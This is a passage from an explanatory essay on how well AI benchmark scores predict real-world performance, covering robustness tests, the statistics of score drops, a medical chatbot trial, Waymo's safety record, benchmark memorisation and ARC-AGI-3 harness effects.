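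Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, found bigger differences between models with similar scores. They reworded problems from three benchmarks, with an average of about 20 usable versions of each, and counted how often a model got the original and every rewording right. On school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B scored 87.6% with the original wording and Granite-3.3-8B scored 86.2%, but Qwen got 27.6% of the problems right in every version and Granite 15.2%. On MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, the two were much closer on this stricter measure, at 15.2% and 13.6%, so the gap on mathematics may not reflect a general difference in robustness.

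Even a small error rate on each version can produce scores this low. A model with an independent 95% chance of answering each version correctly would get 21 versions in a row right only 34% of the time. The best models in the study scored about 38% on the mathematics problems, so they may have lost little accuracy on a typical rewording. A language model checked that each rewording kept the same answer, and Thakur and colleagues didn't measure whether people would agree with its judgments.

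A low-signal test can also reveal a difference that disappears in the average. *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) tested models on questions with and without about 10,000 tokens of nonsense words placed before each question. The table shows five models' results on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The last column gives the average loss on the 10% of questions where the added text did the most harm.

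| Model | Clean accuracy | Change with added text | Loss on worst-hit tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 26.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7% | +2.3 | 17.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 | 15.9 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 47.3 |

GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 had almost the same clean score, and neither lost much accuracy overall. But on the tenth of questions where each model's accuracy fell most, GPT-5.4 lost over two and a half times as much as GPT-5.5. Even a loss of 26 points on a tenth of the questions lowers the overall score by less than 3 points. GPT-5.4 also lost more on its worst-hit questions in two of the other three benchmarks, which makes a fluke less likely.

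Chance alone can make a worst-hit group look bad. If a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, its scores on two sets of 20 attempts will differ by about 13 percentage points on average, even if nothing has changed. Picking out the worst tenth after seeing the results therefore selects partly for bad luck. Zhang and colleagues estimated this effect by resampling the clean answers and subtracted it from the figures in the table.

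The questions most affected by clutter differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation between two models' question-by-question changes averaged zero. A tester therefore couldn't expect a list of clutter-sensitive questions to reveal the next model's weak spots. The models ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, and more reasoning reduced the instability somewhat.

For images, *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a benchmark with 14 kinds of damage that found only a weak correlation between robustness and accuracy. Whether this contradicts the 2021 results depends on how the benchmark defines robustness. If models with clean scores between 40% and 90% each lost between 2 and 6 points at random, the size of the loss would have no relationship to the clean score, but the clean score would still predict the degraded score very well.

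Tests with incomplete instructions give the clearest sign that a model's clean score can fail to predict its low-signal score. Among the five models in AM-Bench, the correlation between success with complete instructions and success with unclear ones was about −0.36, but five models are too few to show that the true relationship is negative.

### Why drops are unreliable

Even if two models' drops differ, the difference may not show up again in a second test. This is a general problem with subtracting one score from another. The reliability of a test is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences rather than random error. If two tests have equally variable scores and independent errors, then:

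reliability of the difference = (mean reliability − correlation) / (1 − correlation)

Suppose clean and degraded scores each have a standard deviation of 10 points across models, or a variance of 100. Suppose also that both tests have a reliability of 0.90, so random error accounts for 10 of that 100, and that the correlation between the two scores is 0.80.

When we subtract one score from the other, their error variances add up to 20. But much of the real variation is common to both scores and cancels out, so the total variance of the drops is 100 + 100 − (2 × 80) = 40. Half of this variance is noise, so the reliability of the drops is only 0.50, even though both tests were reliable.

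The reliability of the drop would be 0.75 if clean and degraded scores had a correlation of 0.60, and zero if they had a correlation of 0.90. So the more closely degraded scores follow clean ones, the more precisely a tester has to measure both for the difference to be informative. Effective robustness has a similar problem, because it also subtracts a figure based on the clean score. The average drop across many models can still be precise, because random errors tend to cancel.

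Using the same items for both tests removes most of the luck from the drop in score, because questions that happen to be easier for a model raise both of its scores. Repeating the test on fresh items would show how much of the difference between models is stable.

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, offer another way to check whether a test can separate models. Their "signal" is the separation between models' scores, which has nothing to do with how faint an input is:

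signal = (highest model score − lowest model score) / mean score

noise = standard deviation of one model's scores near the end of training / its mean score

They measure noise by testing the last few saved copies of a model during training. These copies should be almost equally good, yet one model's accuracy on a science test varied by up to 1.7 percentage points across its last 30 copies.

The researchers then measured how often a benchmark's scores ranked collections of training text in the same order for small models as for larger ones. The ratio of signal to noise accounted for 63% of the variation between benchmarks in how often the rankings agreed. Signal alone and noise alone predicted agreement poorly. The study was about training decisions, so its results don't show that a high ratio makes a benchmark better at predicting performance in use.

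A low-signal test can have a poor ratio because every model gets nearly the same score. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) saw this in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, when they tested agents built on 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They made software tools fail at random and changed the format of the data the tools returned. Most agents coped almost perfectly with both, so those tests barely distinguished between them. Rewording the instructions separated the agents much better.

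Testers can also improve a low-signal test without making it longer. Heineman and colleagues found that some subsets of existing benchmarks had a better ratio than the full sets, with fewer than half the questions. A tester could similarly leave out the levels of noise or blur at which all models succeed or all fail, as long as they confirmed the choice on other models.

### What would show added prediction?

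Added prediction depends on how closely the two tests are related to each other, as well as to performance in use. The share of the variation in performance in use that they can account for together is:

R² = (a² + b² − 2abc) / (1 − c²)

Here, a is the correlation between the clean score and performance in use, b is the correlation between the low-signal score and performance in use, and c is the correlation between the two scores.

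If the clean and low-signal tests each have a correlation of 0.6 with performance in use, the clean score alone accounts for 36% of the variation in that performance. Adding the low-signal score raises this to only 38% if the two tests have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, but to 48% if their correlation is 0.5. A low-signal test that predicts performance as well as the clean one may therefore be barely worth running if the two are highly correlated.

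If the low-signal score had a correlation of 0.3 with performance in use after allowing for the clean score, a study would need about 85 systems, with comparable users and tasks for all of them, to have an 80% chance of detecting that correlation. This may be why nobody seems to have run such a study.

The closest evidence from image classifiers is discouraging. Taori and colleagues tested 204 models under 213 conditions and found that robustness to artificial damage, such as noise and blur, was at best a weak predictor of robustness to naturally different pictures, such as video frames and objects in unusual settings. Many techniques that helped with artificial damage gave no benefit on natural pictures, and the main exception was training on larger and more varied datasets. However, the natural pictures also came from benchmarks, and many were clear, so a noise test might still predict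 how well a model performs with a poor camera.

### Chatbots and patients

In a randomised study of medical advice, AI models' excellent scores when working alone were a very poor guide to how well people did with their help. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked them to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would at home, usually a search engine or a health website.

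When the models received the full description, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

Incomplete messages explain part of this failure. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only some of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user supplied more symptoms later. Across all the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of cases, compared with 94.9% when they were given the full description.

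But participants also left relevant conditions out of their final answers after those conditions had appeared in the conversation, which accounted for more than half of the total loss. A test that gave the models incomplete descriptions might have predicted the loss from missing information, but it would have needed human participants to predict this one.

Bean and colleagues also checked whether two kinds of test could have predicted the results. The first was a set of 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. The models' scores on these questions were largely uncorrelated with how well people did, and in several cases a model scored above 80% where people scored below 20%. Some of the mismatch may be noise, since one of the ten medical problems had only six matching questions.

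The second test replaced the human participants with language models playing patients. It was closer to a low-signal test because the chatbot had to draw out relevant facts that the patient might not volunteer. Simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. Their results had no clear relationship with real people's results on naming conditions, and were only weakly related on choosing a course of action. The simulated patients also behaved too uniformly. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and medical problem, either all ten chose the right action or none did.

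So making a test more realistic didn't make it a good predictor here. But the study covered only three models, all now old, so we can't conclude from it whether a low-signal score would help to choose between models. The participants also imagined their symptoms, and a person in real pain might describe it more fully or less clearly.

### 270 million miles and a construction site

Driverless cars have a much longer record in use. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) gives the company's figures for more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers and 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or worse. *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (TechSpot, 2026) reports an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for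 Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The two sources cover different mileages and may count different kinds of crash, but both report far fewer crashes for Waymo.

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident in San Francisco, a Waymo car tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo had paused its freeway service and made changes after similar incidents in May, but its cars kept entering construction zones. Waymo says the latest incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

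The good crash record is compatible with the failures at closures because a crash rate per mile depends mostly on common situations. Suppose one mile in 10,000 passes a construction closure, and crashes are 100 times as likely on that mile as elsewhere. The overall crash rate would be only about 1% higher than if closures were no more dangerous than other roads. The cars that entered the closure didn't hit anything, so they added nothing to the crash count.

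To judge how well the cars handle closures, we would need to know how many they encountered and how many they wrongly entered. Three wrong entries out of four closures would be terrible, but three out of 10,000 would be much less worrying. The total mileage is also weak evidence about freeway driving, because Waymo started offering passengers freeway trips in California only in November 2025, and its cars could use freeways in just five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

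Poor contrast sensitivity probably doesn't explain these failures. Construction crews use bright cones and signs so that drivers will notice them, and a police car blocking traffic is hard to miss. The cars may have detected everything but misinterpreted it. If so, a test with fog or faint objects wouldn't have revealed the problem.

Waymo's record also can't show whether any test improves predictions. The human crash studies compared hundreds of drivers with different eyesight. Waymo's cars presumably run much the same software at any one time, so the fleet is more like a single driver with very high mileage. Successive versions of the software could stand in for different drivers if Waymo published test scores and incident rates for each. This would also address a concern of Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who told Sataua that the cars and software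 change too often for the total mileage to support firm conclusions. But each version would have far fewer miles, and serious crashes are already rare.

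## Where does the comparison between eye charts and benchmarks fail?

The comparison is weakest at explaining why a score falls. A patient who misreads a faint letter has almost certainly not seen it well enough. A model that gets a degraded question wrong may have processed every word but no longer be able to rely on having memorised the original, or the question may no longer have a single right answer. Scores on undegraded questions can also understate a model's ability if the software around it limits its performance.

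### Thresholds and averages

An acuity score is a threshold, while a benchmark score is an average over a fixed set of questions. How far a benchmark score drops therefore depends on how many of the questions were already near the model's limit, and two benchmarks can show very different drops for the same model and the same damage. This weakens claims about the size of a drop, but is less of a problem for dissociations, where both models answer the same questions.

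AI evaluators can also measure thresholds. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, publishes a "time horizon" for each one. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) describes it as how long humans take to complete software tasks that the AI solves with 50% probability. This is the midpoint of a psychometric function in which task length replaces the faintness of a letter.

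The scale is less even than an eye chart's. Fithian recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems from 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take people 2 minutes. Increasing a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

A time horizon also measures a task's length rather than its clarity. A closer equivalent of the contrast chart would keep the task the same and remove information step by step until the agent failed half the time.

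### No common unit of damage

Two letters of the same size and 3% contrast are equally faint on any eye chart, but benchmarks have no common scale for comparing fog in an image with ten misspellings in a text. Even for one kind of damage, the tester's severity labels can be misleading, as when "mild" glass blur did more harm than "severe" glass blur.

A system that does badly on one low-signal test may therefore not do badly on another. Gemini 2.5 Pro handled random documents but not misleading passages, while DeepSeek-R1 had more trouble with the random documents. AI systems may not have a single ability to handle weak signals, and if they don't, no single test can be the equivalent of the contrast chart.

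Testers could work around this by using people to set the scale. They could add fog until volunteers' accuracy fell from 95% to 80%, do the same with typing errors and traffic noise, and test the models at those settings. The three kinds of damage would then be equally hard for people, though not necessarily for models, which have no trouble with some changes that bother human eyes, such as dimming. The results would still show where a model does worse than a person, which may be what a buyer most wants to know.

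### Two numbers or two hundred

Thurman and colleagues could reconstruct most people's contrast sensitivity curves from their acuity and one letter-contrast score. Human visual systems share a basic design, but AI models differ more from one another. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues measured eight models and found curves of very different shapes, and those curves cover only one kind of visual pattern. No small set of numbers is known to summarise how well a model handles fog, accents, irrelevant documents and missing instructions.

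A doctor can add one short test to the letter chart, but an AI buyer might need dozens. The more tests there are, the more likely it is that one will seem, by chance, to predict performance in use. This weakens the case that extra tests would improve predictions.

Still, researchers had to measure many people to learn that the human curve was so simple, and AI systems may also turn out to be simpler than they look. For the image classifiers that Miller and colleagues tested, the clean score alone almost completely predicted accuracy in fog, a simpler relationship than the one in human eyes. And the human curve isn't always simple, since some people with multiple sclerosis have dips in theirs.

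### Compared with whom?

Doctors compare a patient's score with the scores of people with healthy eyes. AI models have no equivalent healthy group, so a tester must choose a reference before calling a ten-point drop normal or abnormal. The obvious choice is people who answer the same degraded questions, but a "human score" can be defined in several ways.

ARC Prize, an organisation that runs the ARC-AGI series of reasoning tests, tries its puzzles on members of the public. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), between two and ten people attempted each task in the second test, ARC-AGI-2, and ARC Prize kept only tasks that at least two of them solved. A task that only two of ten people solved would therefore qualify, so the results show that people can solve the tasks, but not that a typical person would solve them all.

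The distinction matters for ARC-AGI-3, in which the player must work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games without instructions. People can solve all of the games, but the score also depends on how many moves a player needs. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. A model that scored 40% would therefore be close to the average tester, even though it would look far below human level to a reader who knew only that "humans can solve 100%" of the games.

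Time horizons similarly depend on human reference times. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that if those times were wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon of 10 hours might really be 4 hours or 23. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR's method leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

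A poor reference weakens claims about how good a model is more than it weakens comparisons between models. Without human scores on the same noisy recordings, a tester can't say whether a speech recogniser loses an abnormal amount of accuracy, but can still tell a call centre which recogniser loses the least.

### Guessing on the chart, guessing at work

Every letter on an eye chart has one right answer, which the examiner knows, but an instruction like "send Sam the report" may not have a single right answer. This limits how well even a perfect assistant can do.

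Guessing is also useful in an eye test but risky for an AI assistant. The Pelli-Robson test requires patients to guess, because otherwise cautious patients would seem to have worse eyesight than bold ones who see equally well. An assistant that guessed which Sam a user meant would sometimes send confidential files to the wrong one.

The failures in AM-Bench are therefore evidence about judgement, not about anything resembling contrast sensitivity, so they shouldn't count towards a claim that AI systems have a hidden perceptual loss. They are still evidence for the broader claim that clean scores overstate performance in use, which matters to someone choosing an assistant whether or not the problem has an equivalent in eye testing.

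### Memorised answers

A patient who has memorised the eye chart can recite the bottom line without seeing it, but the examiner can easily switch to a chart with different letters. Benchmark questions are harder to replace, and many are on public websites, where developers collect training text.

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, looked for signs of memorisation in six models, all now old. They had GPT-4o rewrite about 100 questions from the knowledge test MMLU to describe the key people, things or ideas indirectly instead of naming them. The table shows the models' average accuracy.

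| Subject | Original wording | Indirect wording | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 82.3% | 80.2% | 2.1 |
| Mathematics | 41.6% | 36.5% | 5.1 |
| Biology | 79.2% | 70.8% | 8.3 |
| Computer science | 67.7% | 54.1% | 13.5 |
| Law | 63.5% | 43.7% | 19.8 |
| Ethics | 61.5% | 41.6% | 19.8 |

The new questions were fully legible and were meant to require the same knowledge as the originals, so weak perception can't explain the 19.8-point drop. Memorization could, because a model that had learned the answer to a particular string of words would no longer receive that string.

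The evidence that memory caused these drops is indirect, though. Reddy M and Karmakar searched the web for other MMLU questions and listed the 15 subjects with the most questions and answers online, but neither of the subjects they used for law and ethics is on the list. Indirect wording also adds a step, since the model has to work out what the question refers to. The experiment had no human control group to show how much harder this makes the questions. GPT-4o was the only model whose score didn't fall, perhaps because it had written the new versions.

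The samples are also small. Each subject has about 16 questions, so a drop of 19.8 points means that each model got roughly three more questions wrong. The average drop is 11.5 points across subjects but 7.0 across models, although the two should match if every model answered every question.

A different experiment gives a more direct sign of memorisation. Reddy M and Karmakar hid one wrong option in each of 513 questions and asked the models to supply it. On average, the models reproduced its exact wording 14% of the time, and Qwen3-235B did so 21% of the time. Some wrong options are easy to guess from the others, such as the missing number in a regular series, but most would be hard to reproduce word for word without having seen the question.

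Memorisation can also make equally robust models look different. If two models score the same on clean questions but only one has memorised some of the answers, that one may do worse on misspelled or reworded questions even if it reads them just as well as the other.

New questions of similar difficulty can help show how much of a drop in score comes from the noise itself and how much from the model no longer recognising questions it has memorised. Suppose a model scores 90% on old questions and 70% on noisy versions of them, but 80% on new questions and 70% on noisy versions of those. If the noise stops the model from recognising the old questions, half of its 20-point drop on them came from losing the advantage of memorisation and the other half from the noise itself. ARC Prize reduces the problem by reporting top scores only on tasks it hasn't made public.

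Even if memorisation explains much of a drop, the clean score is still misleading, because real users will ask new questions. But the right response would be to write new questions rather than run a low-signal test.

Developers can also train a model on the kind of damage a tester uses. This can be legitimate, since a speech recogniser trained on traffic noise will be better at understanding people who phone from the street. But the training makes the score misleading if the damage in the test is unlike the damage in use. That was probably the case for many of the image classifiers that Taori and colleagues tested, whose resistance to artificial noise and blur often didn't help with natural pictures.

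### When the score is too low

ARC-AGI-3 shows that the harness can make a headline score far too low.

ARC Prize's standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move. The model could still see a record of its moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, and the harness deleted the oldest part of the record once it grew too long. OpenAI found that its models had to work out the game again on every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games nearly tripled.

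OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize later tested a newer model itself and found the same effect, which it reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes ARC Prize's results for GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

| Model | Date (2026) | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | July | 13.3% | 38.3% |
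| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

GPT-6 Astra's score depended more on the setup than on how much the model reasoned. At its lowest reasoning level, it scored 17.5% on the standard setup and 98.0% on the adapted one. With reasoning turned off, it scored 96.7% on the adapted setup, well above its best score on the standard setup.

Eye clinics deal with this by recording whether a patient wore glasses for the test. ARC Prize now similarly reports both the standard and adapted scores. It keeps the standard setup because that setup gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and because it thinks a future system with human-level general intelligence should be able to win by keeping its own notes. The adapted score is the better guide for people whose software preserves the model's reasoning, and the lower, standard score is better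 for people whose software discards it.

Mixing the two kinds of score can badly distort apparent progress. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how people compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the standard setup, a rise of 92 points. With the standard setup for both models, the rise is 55 points, which is still very large. ARC Prize's *Results* also seems to put both kinds of score in a single column, where GPT-5.6 has 7.78% and GPT-6 has 99.95%.

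The result also suggests that AI agents can sometimes cope with missing information. Nobody tells the player the goal of an ARC-AGI-3 game, yet with the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median successful person on 96% of levels. But unlike an agent asked to "send Sam the report", the player can try things safely and see whether they work.

Old ciphers look even more like noise. In *'Mixed feelings'*, the news agency AFP reported in October 2026 that people using general-purpose AI models had solved dozens of historical ciphers. Carter Church, an engineer, used GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. People announce successes like this but seldom mention the ciphers that a model failed to crack. However, Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said that AI had helped to crack most of the list since mid-September,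 so these successes aren't just a few lucky cases.

The ciphers are weaker evidence than ARC-AGI-3 that scores understate ability, because there is no earlier codebreaking score to compare them with. They also don't show that the models can see faint signals, because the symbols in a cipher can be legible and the whole message present, though hidden from anyone without the key. Once a solver finds the right key, the message becomes readable, so it is usually clear that the answer is right.

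### Clear inputs or checkable answers?

That last point suggests a different explanation of where benchmarks mislead. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and on open-ended ones. On this account, a benchmark can overstate ability even if its questions are as messy as real life, because it includes only questions whose answers someone can check.

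Such a gap may arise because developers improve models by rewarding successful attempts (reinforcement learning). A computer can check a proof or a program automatically, but it can't easily check whether a research idea was worth pursuing. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, expected that model to have the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses when it came out.

If weak signals are the main problem, models should do well on open-ended tasks with clear instructions and badly on checkable tasks with degraded inputs. If the main problem is that some answers are hard to check, the reverse should be true. The ciphers, and the speech recognisers that beat people in noise, fit the second prediction.

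In Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR asked models to design new tests of AI and, in a separate task, to score philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff didn't consider any of the AI-designed tests useful, and the models scored arguments less well than people did. Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. That finding is hard to interpret without knowing how human papers on the same topics would have fared, since reviewers at good conferences reject most human papers too.

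Other results fit neither account. The pictures of tangled loops that GPT-5.5 got wrong were clear, and the answers were easy to check. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool seemed highly accurate in internal validation but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It failed even though doctors can eventually establish whether a patient had sepsis.

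It also matters who can check the answers. In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT Codex 5.2 to write 20 scripts for a 2016 statistics contest, each estimating a treatment's effect in 7,700 simulated datasets. The instructions were detailed, and the organisers knew the true answers. Three scripts crashed, eight did about as well as the contest's middle-ranking entries, and two were wrong by more than 100 billion standard deviations. The model couldn't see the datasets, so it had no easy way to notice that its answers were absurd. The human contestants couldn't see the datasets either, and none made errors that large. But they were specialists who had chosen to enter, and Codex 5.2 is no longer a leading model.

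Horizons based on benchmarks are much longer than those based on companies' own work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds that, at an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's in-house figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The benchmark-based figures are estimated from a broader index of AI ability, and the companies may count success differently. But even a gap a quarter of that size would be far larger than the drops from fog or ordinary typing errors. The gap doesn't show which account is right, because work inside a company is typically less clearly specified and harder to check than a benchmark task.

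AM-Bench is the best evidence for the weak-signal account. Success more than halved when the instructions became unclear, even though a tester could check the outcomes. But removing part of an instruction can also stop the agent from checking its own work, because it may no longer know the goal. The OSWorld experiment has the same ambiguity, because the new wording made the tasks both clearer and easier to check. To separate the two effects, a tester would have to keep the instructions vague but let the agent find out whether each attempt had succeeded. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues came close when they told Kimi 2.5 only that it had failed and let it try again, which made it more consistent than clearer wording did.
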